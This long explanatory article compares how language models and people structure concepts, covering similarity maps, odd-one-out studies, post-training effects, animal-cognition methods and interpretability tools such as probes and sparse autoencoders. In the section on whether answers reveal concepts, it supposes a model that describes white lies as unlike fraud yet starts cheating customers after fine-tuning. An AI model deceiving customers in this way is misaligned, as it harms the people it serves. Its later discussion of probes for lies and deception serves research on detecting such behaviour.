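The correlation for consonants is only 0.57 mostly because people's ratings were inconsistent. Two halves of the human ratings for consonants correlated at only 0.63 with each other, compared with 0.95 for pitch.

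Western listeners' map of pitch is a helix. The tones rise from low to high, and each note sits above the same note an octave lower because these listeners hear the two as alike. The map made from GPT-3's ratings was also a helix, with each turn spanning 12 semitones, or one octave. GPT-4 might have looked up the frequencies in a memorized table of musical notes, so Marjieh and colleagues put every tone slightly out of tune. GPT-4's ratings still correlated just as highly with people's.

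The model may still have learned the helix from books about music. When asked to explain its ratings, GPT-4 mentioned octaves in 10 of the 13 comparisons where one frequency was double the other. A matching map shows that a model's ratings have the same structure as people's, but the model may be repeating what people have written about their own perception.

GPT-4's ratings of how similar colours are gave the familiar colour wheel, but its colour words didn't always cover the same colours as ours. In a separate test with 330 colours and a list of 15 names, "turquoise" was GPT-4's usual choice for 46 of the colours but people's for only 15. A map of similarities wouldn't reveal this mismatch, because it doesn't show where one colour name stops applying and another starts.

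### What text leaves out

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) looked for differences systematically in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They had four models rate about 4,442 words on 18 features that people had already rated. Seven of the features don't refer directly to the senses, such as how exciting a thing is. Six concern the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five concern movement, such as how much they experience it by moving their torso.

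People disagree about such things, so Xu and colleagues compared each model with individual people and those people with one another. The table gives the number of features for which they found no evidence that the model agreed with people less than people agreed with one another.

| Features | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not about the senses or movement (7) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
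| Senses (6) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Movement (5) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Xu and colleagues also used representational similarity analysis to check whether the models arranged the words as people do. Google's models did much worse on both sensory and motor features than on the other seven. For OpenAI's models, the correlation was only about 0.02 lower for sensory features but 0.21 lower for motor ones. Controlling for how concrete the words were left the pattern much the same, so concreteness alone doesn't explain the gap. One explanation they offer is that people seldom write about the movements that go with a thing. A text might mention that someone picked a flower but probably wouldn't describe how their fingers moved.

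Training on pictures may close part of the gap. GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on pictures as well as text, and they improved most over their text-only predecessors on features related to vision. How closely a feature was related to vision explained 70 per cent of the variation in improvement between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 26 per cent between PaLM and Gemini. The newer models also differed in other ways, so pictures may not account for all of the improvement. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4's advantage was no larger for colours than for pitch or taste, and that it matched people slightly less well when given the colours as images than when given their codes.

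More recent models do better on word meanings in general. *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment* found that ratings by GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were structured much like people's, though not identically. The models had trouble reproducing the variety among people, so a model can match the average person's map without matching the range of people's maps.

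### The odd one out among 1,854 objects

The largest comparisons use the odd-one-out task, with photographs of the same 1,854 kinds of object that Zheng and colleagues used. People disagree about triplets with no obvious odd one out, such as a knife, a table and a candelabra. Because of this disagreement, a model can match at most about 67 per cent of people's choices, compared with 33 per cent by guessing. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers estimated this limit by giving each of 1,000 triplets to 25 people.

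Muttenthaler and colleagues tested a wide range of image networks on sets of three pictures, treating the two with the most similar hidden states as the pair and the third as the odd one out. A network's accuracy at classifying photographs barely correlated with its agreement with people (0.099). Agreement depended heavily on the training data and the training goal, but hardly at all on the network's size or design. The networks represented animals and food well, but did poorly when the choice depended on whether an object was related to sport or royalty.

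Part of the gap again came from how the networks weighted different dimensions. The researchers used people's choices to learn a linear transformation, which can stretch, shrink and combine the dimensions of a network's hidden states but can't add information. The transformation substantially improved agreement with people, even on photographs that weren't used to learn it and in tasks where people arranged pictures on a screen. So the hidden states already contained much of the necessary information, but the distances between them didn't reflect its importance to people.

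The human collection has since grown to about 4.7 million choices, which yield 66 dimensions instead of Zheng and colleagues' 49. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, applied the same method to models' choices. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, report that the models, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, also gave 66 dimensions each. Many were easy to name, such as "animal-related" or "fine-grained pattern", and the models' maps aligned strongly with the human one. According to Xinhua (2025), models that take pictures as well as text made choices more like people's. Having the same number of dimensions doesn't prove that the dimensions are the same, because each one would also need a match in the other map.

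### Dimensions that people can't name

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) did this kind of matching between models. They gave 162 image models 12 photographs of each of the 1,854 kinds of object and calculated how similar each model's hidden states were for every pair of photographs. They reduced each model's table of similarities to 50 dimensions, then scored each of the 8,100 dimensions by how closely it matched its best counterpart in the other models, using a one-to-one pairing.

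The scores ran from almost 0 to 0.54, where 1 would mean that every other model had an identical dimension. Repeated runs on the same model typically agreed at about 0.84, so random variation in the method explains only part of the differences. People looked at the photographs that scored highest on a sample of the dimensions and tried to find what those photographs had in common. They saw no pattern in 78 per cent of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4 per cent of the most shared ones. The most shared dimensions mostly grouped photographs by meaning, for example as animals or food.

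The shared dimensions were also better at predicting which object people would choose as the odd one out. The more widely shared half of a model's dimensions predicted the choice correctly 42 per cent of the time on average, and the other half 37 per cent. Both figures are much closer to guessing than to the human limit.

The unshared dimensions were just as important to the models' similarity structures as the shared ones. A tester who looked only for dimensions with human names would therefore miss much of what makes an image model treat two objects as similar. Some of the nameless dimensions may be artifacts of the analysis, since a sum of 50 non-negative parts can't capture every way a network might store information. But a dimension that no one can name could still affect which pictures a model confuses.

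### Moving the lizard

If a map affects what a model does, changing the map should change the model's behaviour on other tasks. Google DeepMind tried this with a method called AligNet, presented in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Nature*, November 2025). In an example from *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025), most people shown a fox, a starfish and a cat choose the starfish as the odd one out, but most image models choose the cat, apparently because of its background and texture.

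The researchers made a "teacher" by adding a small adapter to an existing image network and training only the adapter on people's choices. Training a large network directly on these choices doesn't work well, because they cover only a few thousand images and the network loses many of its other skills. The teacher's choices matched people's 61.7 per cent of the time. The researchers then used the teacher to generate millions of choices about a million other images, and fine-tuned several "student" networks to reproduce them.

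The researchers tested the students on new odd-one-out choices collected from 473 people. The ranges in the table cover the different networks, and the last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

| Objects in the triplet | Before training (%) | After training (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From broadly different categories | 36–57 | 66–69 | 62 |
| From the same category | 46–63 | 59–63 | 66 |

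The students scored 66 to 69 per cent, above the human figure, because they had learned to choose what most people choose, and any one person sometimes differs from the majority. On a third set of triplets, which tested the boundaries between categories, many of the networks were already close to people before the training. They could tell a lizard from a plant, for example, but one network placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of their colour, texture or background. After the training, it placed lizards closer to other animals. GPT-4 had the opposite problem with turquoise, where its similarities matched people's but its boundary didn't.

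The students also became uncertain about the same triplets as people. For broadly different categories, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and the time people took to decide rose from at most 0.18 before the training to about 0.5 after it.

### Did anything else change?

The new maps did affect performance on other tasks. When Muttenthaler and colleagues had the students learn to classify images from one example per category, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 cases. The students also did better when the test images came from different subgroups than the training images, and on photographs chosen because networks tend to get them wrong, where the gains reached 9.5 percentage points.

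A better arrangement of categories should have this effect. If a network places lizards near plants, a single picture of a lizard is a poor guide to what other animals look like. But each of these tests trained a simple new classifier on the students' hidden states, so they were especially likely to show the benefits of a better map. Some of the gain may also have come from the teacher, a powerful network whose knowledge of images the students learned along with the human judgments.

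The results for vision-language models are less clear. E, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, tried to teach such models both people's choices and the reasons for them. For each triplet, they removed the 66 human dimensions one at a time to find the one whose removal most changed the predicted choice. A language model then wrote an explanation based on that dimension, for example that two of the objects are made of metal. They fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen3-VL on 80,000 of these examples, mixed with about 228,000 examples of ordinary tasks.

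| Model | Answering at once (%) | Reasoning first (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | 41.5 | 53.4 | 56.8 |
| 8 billion weights | 40.5 | 52.3 | 57.0 |
| 30 billion weights | 37.1 | 55.4 | 56.2 |

The figures are the models' rates of agreement with people on 453,642 new triplets, where the limit was about 69 per cent. Most of the improvement came from letting the models reason before they answered, which required no training. The largest model gained 18 points from reasoning and less than one more from fine-tuning. When it answered without reasoning, it seemed to have almost nothing in common with people, though its weights were the same as when it reasoned.

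Telling the smallest model which dimension had decided people's choices didn't help either. When E and colleagues added that dimension, such as "metal", to the prompt, the model's agreement with people fell from 53.4 to 49.0 per cent.

After the fine-tuning, the three models gained 3 to 4 points on MMMU, a test with questions from many academic subjects. On MMBench, a more general test, two lost 1.6 and 3.6 points and the third stayed about the same. The ordinary tasks in the training data could have caused some of these changes, so the experiment doesn't show whether making the models' choices more like people's affected their other abilities.

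### From objects to morals

Nearly all this evidence concerns objects and sensory qualities. A person could photograph and name all 1,854 kinds of object. A few of the 66 dimensions are abstract, such as "valuable", but E and colleagues point out that these don't show that the map covers abstract thought.

Maps of language tend to match less well. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) compared people and models on sarcasm, slang and other kinds of sentence. The models' individual ratings were fairly close to people's, but their patterns of similarity between sentences matched people's less closely, and always less closely than people's patterns matched each other. *Aligned Machine* (2026) tested models that turn images and text into comparable lists of numbers. The models agreed with people's judgments 59 to 64 per cent of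 the time when comparing two images, but less often when comparing two texts, and some fell below 50 per cent. The result for texts rests on only 100 comparisons.

Researchers studying moral concepts have so far looked inside models instead of collecting similarity judgments. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) starts from a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into six kinds: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each kind, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe to tell moral sentences from neutral ones using the hidden states of small language models. Each probe has a direction in the space of hidden states. If all six had pointed the same way, the model would only have been detecting that a sentence was about morality, and if they had been at right angles, the six kinds would have had nothing in common.

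The models' directions for the six kinds of moral concept had an average pairwise cosine of about 0.26, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. For a comparable set of non-moral concepts, the average was 0.013. So the models distinguished the six kinds but also represented something the kinds have in common.

The theory also predicts that care, fairness and liberty, which protect individuals, will form one group and that loyalty, authority and sanctity, which hold communities together, will form another. Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of this, and the most consistent pair was care and sanctity, one from each group. But the test could hardly have confirmed the prediction, because there are only ten ways to divide six things into two groups of three, so even a perfect match would arise by chance one time in ten.

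*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the stronger claim that models' encoding of moral concepts is "isomorphic to human judgment", meaning that the two have the same structure. Its evidence is that models separate the kinds of moral concern much as people do when they label texts. This is compatible with Reblitz-Richardson's results, since a model could separate the six kinds perfectly and still arrange them differently from people. Neither study shows whether a model would treat a broken promise as more like a theft or more like an insult.

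Nobody seems to have made a map of harm or deception from the judgments of both people and models. Making one wouldn't take an enormous experiment. Forty cases of dishonesty make 780 pairs, and 20 human ratings of each pair would come to 15,600, a small fraction of the 390,819 judgments used to test Shepard's law on photographs. Collecting 20 ratings per pair would be worthwhile because people probably disagree more about lies than about rocks. With only one or two, an experimenter couldn't tell whether a model differed from people in general or people simply disagreed with each other.

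## Do a model's answers show the concepts it uses?

When a pigeon mistakes one letter for another, its mistake is part of the behaviour that the experimenter wants to explain. A language model that rates how similar two lies are is instead commenting on them, and its rating, like its definition of a lie, may have little to do with how it treats lies elsewhere. For example, people often say that a white lie is nothing like fraud. A model could repeat this whenever someone asks, yet start cheating customers after a trainer fine-tunes it on white lies. Its ratings would then show how people talk about lies rather than which lies the model itself groups together.

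*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) tested whether a language model's answers about grammar draw on its own knowledge. A model assigns a probability to any piece of text, so researchers can compare the probabilities of two sentences without asking the model anything. They can also ask it which sentence is grammatical. If the answers drew on the model's own knowledge, they should match its probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model, such as one trained in the same way from different random starting weights. The study found no evidence that they did.

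### Has the model read the results?

A model's training data may also include the human ratings that an experimenter compares its answers with. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used psychological questionnaires. The models could recall the questions, score responses to them, and adjust their own answers to reach a chosen score.

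*Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) discusses the same problem with ratings of how concrete words are. A model trained on people's ratings for "table" and "freedom" can reproduce them without being able to rate a word that nobody has rated. If the developer has published the training data, researchers can search it for the ratings. If the ratings are there, researchers need to test the model on new words and collect human ratings for those words.

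Testing a model on new items rules out memorized ratings, but the model could still be applying what people say about similarity to pairs it has never seen. To find out whether its answers reflect something more general, an experimenter has to compare them with its answers in other tasks.

### Three tasks, one map?

If a subject's concept of a cobra is close to its concept of a boa and far from its concept of a turtle, the subject should rate the cobra and the boa as very similar, choose the boa over the turtle as the better match for a cobra, and list features that show the two snakes have more in common than the cobra and the turtle do. Each task also distorts the answers in its own way. Ratings depend on how the subject uses the scale, and lists of features depend on what is easy to put into words. A pattern that appears in all three tasks is therefore more likely to come from the concept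 than from any one task.

Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, used this test on 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. For the first task, they used features that Belgian students had listed in Dutch and four raters' judgments of which features applied to which things. In the second task, 18 people in the United States each chose 200 times which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. In the third task, ten people rated all 435 pairs from 1 to 7.

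GPT-3 did the same tasks. It listed 580 different features and then answered 17,400 yes-or-no questions about whether each thing had each feature. The researchers made a three-dimensional map from each set of answers and compared the maps using the squared Procrustes correlation. This is the share of the variation in one map that another accounts for once the two are aligned.

| Tasks compared | People | GPT-3 |
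|---|---|---|
| Features and triplets | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Features and ratings | 0.84 | below 0.5 |
| Triplets and ratings | 0.72 | below 0.5 |

People's maps agreed well, even though the tasks, participants and languages differed. GPT-3's highest figure only equals people's lowest. But most of the disagreement comes from GPT-3's ratings, which also matched people's maps poorly:

| GPT-3's map from | People's features | People's triplets | People's ratings |
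|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Triplets | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Ratings | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.51 |

GPT-3 might have used different similarities when it gave ratings, or it might just have been bad at using a seven-point scale. Later models are much better at using such scales. For example, GPT-4o's ratings of rocks predicted how people sorted the rocks.

Two models from Google, FLAN-T5-XXL and FLAN-UL2, had more basic problems. FLAN-T5-XXL's ratings did not separate the tools from the reptiles. Both models chose "alligator" over "spanner" as the better match for "shovel". When asked whether a caiman or a crocodile was more similar to a shovel, FLAN-UL2 answered "Dangerous", which is better evidence of how well it follows instructions than of its concept of a shovel.

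The human figures may also make people look more coherent than they are. Each human map combines the answers of a group, so the study doesn't show whether any one person's ratings match the same person's triplets. Two maps can also agree quite well just because both separate the tools from the reptiles. Suppose that both maps put the two groups eight units apart but scatter the items within each group at random, with a standard deviation of one unit in each dimension. The squared correlation would still be about 0.7, although the maps agree only on which items are tools and which are reptiles. A better test would compare the maps separately for the tools and for the reptiles.

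### What has changed since GPT-3?

Suresh and colleagues suspect that language models have no stable concepts underlying their answers across different tasks. They cite theories in which a common core of knowledge guides human behaviour across tasks. GPT-3, however, computes its representation of a word partly from the surrounding words, so a new question could change which things it represents as similar.

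But representations that depend on context can still have a fairly stable structure. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used representations from a later model, LLaMA3-70B, to predict how people judge similarity, categorize things, and rate them on particular features. This shows that one model's representations can support several kinds of judgment, but not that the model's own answers depend on those representations.

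Nobody seems to have repeated all three tasks with the leading models of late 2026. A follow-up by the same research group, *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts* (2025), used language models to help compile lists of features.

Other tests of consistency give mixed results for newer models. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, a model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, such as a slant rhyme, and then judged in a separate query whether what it had written was an example. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is equivalent to guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem before answering, scored 0.03 and 0.04. In a second test, the models wrote exam questions, answered them and marked the answers. On a similar scale, o3-mini scored 0.66 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.50, so a model that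 is consistent in one task may not be in another.

### Should the maps agree?

People's odd-one-out choices show that their concepts also shift with context. Disagreement between a model's maps is therefore a mismatch only if people's maps agree more closely with each other in the same tasks.

With emotions, people's answers matched their own ratings less well than models' answers did. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), which now includes models from 2026, had 72 people and eight models imagine everyday situations in which they felt a named emotion, then rate each situation on 17 scales, such as how pleasant it was. The researchers also asked which scales best separated one emotion from another, and compared each subject's answers with the scales on which that subject's own ratings differed most. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest average correlation of the models, at 0.55. For people, the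 average was 0.06, which could be chance.

Noise probably lowered the human figure, because only about four people rated each situation and they agreed only modestly. Noise is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since the average ratings for each emotion correlated at 0.91 between random halves of the participants.

The models may be consistent because they have learned the standard account of guilt from psychology texts, which would bring back the original objection. The 17 questions come word for word from a well-known 1985 psychology study, and a model could use the standard account both to rate the situations and to say which scales matter. Agreement between tasks is good evidence that the results aren't caused by one response format, but it doesn't rule out this explanation.

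The models' ratings also varied less than people's across situations involving the same emotion. A simple classifier tried to identify the emotion from the ratings of a situation, with 1 as a perfect score. It scored between 0.63 and 0.80 with the models' ratings but only 0.26 with people's. A model's concept of an emotion can therefore be more coherent than the human one and still not match it. A model that responds to every case of guilt as the typical case could give poor advice to someone whose guilt is unusual.

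People and models may also interpret the word "similar" differently. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) gives a few examples in which people matched "cat" with "meow", while models matched it with "rat". The people may have matched by association and the models by type, in which case they could still have the same concept of a cat.

An experimenter can test similarity without using the word by asking about something that depends on it. For example, the model could read that a company has banned one misleading sales tactic, and then decide which other tactics the ban should cover. If the model's similarity ratings predict these decisions, the ratings reflect more than how it answers questions about similarity.

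### The base model or the assistant?

The first stage of training produces a *base model*, which continues the text it receives. *Post-training* then turns it into an assistant that follows instructions, and sometimes teaches it to reason step by step or process images. The two versions can respond differently, so an experimenter has to choose which one to study.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, compared large language models on transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. In one experiment, people pressed a key to show whether strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" were English words. The researchers scored each model by the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual response. A probability of 80 per cent gives a score of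 0.22 and one of 50 per cent gives 0.69, so lower scores mean better predictions.

Nearly every post-trained model predicted people's responses less well than its base model did. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations for training to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning and 0.07 for images. These effects are small, but the effect of training to follow instructions has grown with each generation of the Qwen models:

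| Generation | Loss from instruction training (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

The base models improved over the same period. Binz and colleagues found that an assistant's most likely answer didn't match people's responses as often as the base model's did, so the loss isn't just due to assistants being too certain when people's answers vary. Telling the models a participant's age, nationality and other details made almost no difference.

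These results show that an experimenter can't assume that what is true of the base model is true of the assistant, but they don't show that the assistant's concepts are less human. The loss was largest in experiments on language and reasoning, and post-training teaches models to avoid many of the errors people make in reasoning tasks, so a response that is less like a person's may be a better one. The measure also favours base models, because they learned to do what it tests, which is to continue a transcript.

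Post-training can also make models more like people. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a model post-trained on people's responses in psychology experiments. It predicted people's responses better by 0.28 standard deviations, even on new tasks. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) also found that training a model on the answers people give makes it more like them, but that training it on the answers they prefer can make it less like them.

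For safety, it is usually best to test the assistant, since people use that version. The base model is more useful for studying what a model learned from text, and comparing the two can show where a mismatch began. *Too Categorical to be Human* compared versions of Olmo 3 from different stages of training. The model at first separated emotions less sharply than people do, and the sharp separation appeared after a middle stage of training with a lot of text about reasoning, before post-training. Post-training made the model more decisive about which number to give but barely changed how it arranged the emotions. Developers don't release the base versions of some large models, so this comparison isn't always possible.

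### Advice from animal research

Animal psychologists have long had to deal with misleading answers. In the early 1900s, a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. Mitchell recounts in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* how the psychologist Oscar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when the horse couldn't see their face. Hans was watching for small changes of expression that showed when to stop tapping.

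Mitchell's group found a similar problem in language models. The models had to work out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. When they produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule only about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 90 per cent for people. The researchers had represented the colours as numbers, and one model, Gemini, based a rule on the size of these numbers.

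*Position: Principles of Animal Cognition for LLM Evaluations* (Rane and colleagues, 2025) applies methods from animal research to *transitive inference*, the ability to conclude that A is bigger than C because A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C. Wasps and rats can pass tests of it. GPT-4o could define it well and solved simple problems perfectly, so the researchers changed the problems:

| What GPT-4o had to compare | Correct (%) |
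|---|---|
| Letters, in short problems | 100 |
| Animals, listed from largest to smallest | 97 |
| Random strings of characters | 92 |
| Animals, listed in the reverse of their real order | 78 |
| Words whose order it had to learn from feedback | 40 |

The reversed list tests whether the model relies on what it already knows about animals. A model that knows elephants are bigger than mice can answer many questions about animals without making any inference, but that knowledge gives the wrong answer when the prompt puts the mouse first. GPT-4o's lower score suggests that it relied partly on such knowledge. It did fairly well with the random strings, about which it had presumably read nothing.

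New stimuli can reveal larger problems. Mitchell describes puzzles in which the solver must, for example, change "pqrs" in the same way that "abc" changes to "abd". When Lewis and Mitchell based such puzzles on alphabets with the letters in a different order, people did about as well as before, but the GPT models did much worse.

The experiment in the last row of the table used a different format. GPT-4o saw two words at a time, chose one, and was told whether it was right. The seven words had a hidden order, and GPT-4o saw only neighbouring pairs, ten times each. It learned each pair within five trials, but when it had to choose between words that had never appeared together, such as the second and the sixth, it did no better than chance. Rane and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o had no general ability to make transitive inferences. That may be too strong, because the model might not have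 detected that the words had an order. People would have to do the same 60 trials to show how hard the order is to detect.

The pattern of errors can also help to explain a result. People, pigeons and macaques find it easier to compare items that are further apart in the order, and GPT-4o showed the same pattern with the lists of animals and strings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* calls the search for such patterns "signature testing". Many processes can produce correct answers, but fewer can also produce the same errors. Shared errors still don't prove that GPT-4o reasons as people do, since some psychologists explain transitive inference in animals by simple learned associations.

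A test can also make a subject look less able than it is. *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) describes early experiments in which dogs seemed unable to keep track of a hidden reward. The experimenters moved the reward inside a container, and the dogs watched the container instead. Later tests without this distraction suggest that dogs can keep track of hidden objects.

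Language models have had a similar problem with adding large numbers. If a model's software splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left, 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, while 234567 becomes 234 and 567, so the hundreds, tens and units are in different positions within the groups. Splitting from the right turns the first number into 1, 234 and 567, so its groups line up with those of the second. Voudouris and colleagues report that this change can greatly improve a model's arithmetic. The earlier errors came partly from how the model received the numbers, so they were poor evidence that it couldn't add.

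Even a well-designed test may not show how a subject produces its answers. Animal researchers sometimes use the word "functional" to avoid claiming more than they know. Adult meerkats give their pups injured prey to practise on, and do so less as the pups grow up. Researchers can call this "functional teaching" without claiming that the adults know what the pups have yet to learn. Rane and colleagues recommend using the word in the same way for language models. A model that distinguishes lies from honest mistakes as people do would have a functional concept of lying, whatever process produces its answers.

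## What do probes and other interpretability tools measure?

We can know that a model has a functional concept of lying without knowing what happens inside it between reading a statement and giving a verdict. *Interpretability* researchers try to find out by examining a network's weights and hidden states, and sometimes by changing them. Developers don't publish these numbers for some of the most capable models, so outside researchers mostly study models that anyone can download.

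### Linear probes

To train a linear probe, a researcher runs labelled sentences through a model and records the hidden state h at one layer for each sentence. A small classifier then learns to predict the labels from the hidden states alone:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here P is the probability that the label applies, and w·h is a weighted sum of the entries of h. Training adjusts the probe's weights w and offset b but leaves the model unchanged.

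Suppose that a model's hidden states have just two entries, and that a probe for lies ends up with w = (2, −1) and b = −1:

| Statement | Hidden state | w·h + b | Probability of "lie" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fraud | (2, 0.5) | 2.5 | 92 |
| A fib | (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 62 |
| An honest description | (0, 1) | −2 | 12 |

If the probe also does well on new sentences, a weighted sum of the hidden state is enough to recover the label. This may be weak evidence of what the model has learned, because a network with random weights can preserve information about its input. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found that a linear classifier could recover a simple property of the input from an untrained network with at least 98 per cent accuracy.

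In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare such results with a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis tested many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for chance, so it found some that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. Méloux and colleagues point out that most kinds of interpretability tool, including probes, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. One control is to train the same probe on an untrained copy of the network and see how much worse the probe does.

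Training a probe is also a kind of discrimination training, with the labelled examples as S+ and S−. If every lie in the examples is both false and meant to mislead, the probe may learn to detect falsity, intent to mislead, or a mixture of the two. The probe therefore needs a transfer test as much as the model does.

### Present but unused

A probe can read the right property and still mislead a researcher about the model's concept. Suppose the model trained on used-car stories records falsity (F) and intent to mislead (I) as separate entries in its hidden state, each 0 or 1, and its score for "deceptive" is 8F − 4. A probe for intent that puts all its weight on I can get every case right. But the model's score doesn't depend on I, so the model gives a true statement meant to mislead only a 2 per cent chance of being deceptive and a sincere mistake a 98 per cent chance.

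A probe trained on human labels tests for the human concept, and it can detect that concept even if the model never uses it. Similarly, the pigeons with the artificial seeds could detect a feature that never came to control their pecking.

A generalization gradient shows which cases the model treats alike, but not how it produces its responses. For example, a flat curve between honest mistakes and frauds doesn't show whether the model lacks information about the speaker's intent or has it but doesn't use it. A probe can help to distinguish these. If it predicts intent well from the trained model but badly from an untrained copy, the trained model probably contains the information. If the probe fails, the information may still be there in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

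### A probe's own gradient

A researcher can also run a probe on a graded series of cases. In this invented example, a seller says that a car is undamaged. The researcher trains a probe for lies on undamaged cars and cars with bent frames, then tests it on the cases in between. The last column shows how often the model itself calls the statement a lie.

| Actual damage | Probe's score (w·h + b) | Probe's probability of "lie" (%) | Model's answer is "lie" (%) |
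|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3 | 5 | 2 |
| A scratch | −1 | 27 | 4 |
| A dented door | 1 | 73 | 12 |
| A bent frame | 3 | 95 | 90 |

The probe's scores differ as much between a scratch and a dent as between a dent and a bent frame, but the model's answers barely change until the frame is bent. The hidden states evidently contain differences that have little effect on the answers.

The probe's probabilities put the boundary of "lie" between a scratch and a dent. The position of this boundary depends on b, which the training labels determine, so it isn't the model's own boundary. If the researcher had included dented doors among the honest examples, the boundary would have moved without any change to the model. The S-shape of the probabilities comes from the formula, so it is better to plot the raw scores.

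### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only a property for which someone has supplied labels. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that looks for recurring patterns without labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions, often thousands, and tries to rebuild each hidden state from a few of them:

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

The d's are the directions, and the z's say how strongly each one is present. Training minimizes

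|h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt state. The second is a penalty that pushes most of the z's to zero, much like the one Zheng and colleagues used to find 49 dimensions in people's odd-one-out choices. Researchers then look at the texts in which a direction is strongly present and give the direction a name, such as "forgery".

The names are therefore human guesses about what the texts have in common. The method also favours strong signals. Suppose λ is 0.2 and a hidden state contains a direction with a strength of 1. Including that direction at full strength reduces the squared error by 1 and adds only 0.2 to the penalty. For a direction with a strength of 0.1, the error falls by 0.01 but the penalty rises by 0.02, so the total is lower if the autoencoder leaves it out. Lampinen and colleagues warn that these tools may neglect weak features that matter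 to the model's computations.

Researchers can test how much an autoencoder has lost by putting its rebuilt states back into the model and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that doing this at a single layer usually made a language model predict text as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. That estimate applies to the autoencoders of the time, but the test is still useful for newer ones.

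### Activation patching

A researcher has to change part of a network to find out whether that part affects the answer. In *activation patching*, the researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies some of the hidden state from the first run into the second, and lets the second run continue.

Suppose that a dealer calls a forged vase genuine in two stories, but knows it is forged only in the first. The model's score for "lie" is 4 for the first story and −4 for the second. If copying the hidden state at one word and one layer from the first story into the second raises the second score to 2, this patch has closed (2 + 4)/(4 + 4), or 75 per cent, of the gap between the two scores.

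Something at that point in the network evidently affects the verdict, but it could represent the dealer's knowledge, the dealer's guilt or just the word "knows". The researcher needs to test other pairs of stories to find out which, as in any transfer test. A narrower version of the method changes the hidden state along only one direction, as Cacioli did with the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers.

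*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes two further limits. A strong change to one feature can overwhelm the effects of others, so a researcher may mistake one of several mechanisms for the only one. Researchers also tend to use other tools to choose which features to change, so they won't test a feature that those tools have missed.

### Turning activity into words

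Some newer tools describe hidden states in ordinary language. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses the effects of small changes in a network's activity to identify the words that correspond to a hidden state in a middle layer. It is prone to noise, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, built a version that sorts the hidden states into groups, mostly discards the groups that give poor results, and filters out spurious words. In their tests, this version was better at revealing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

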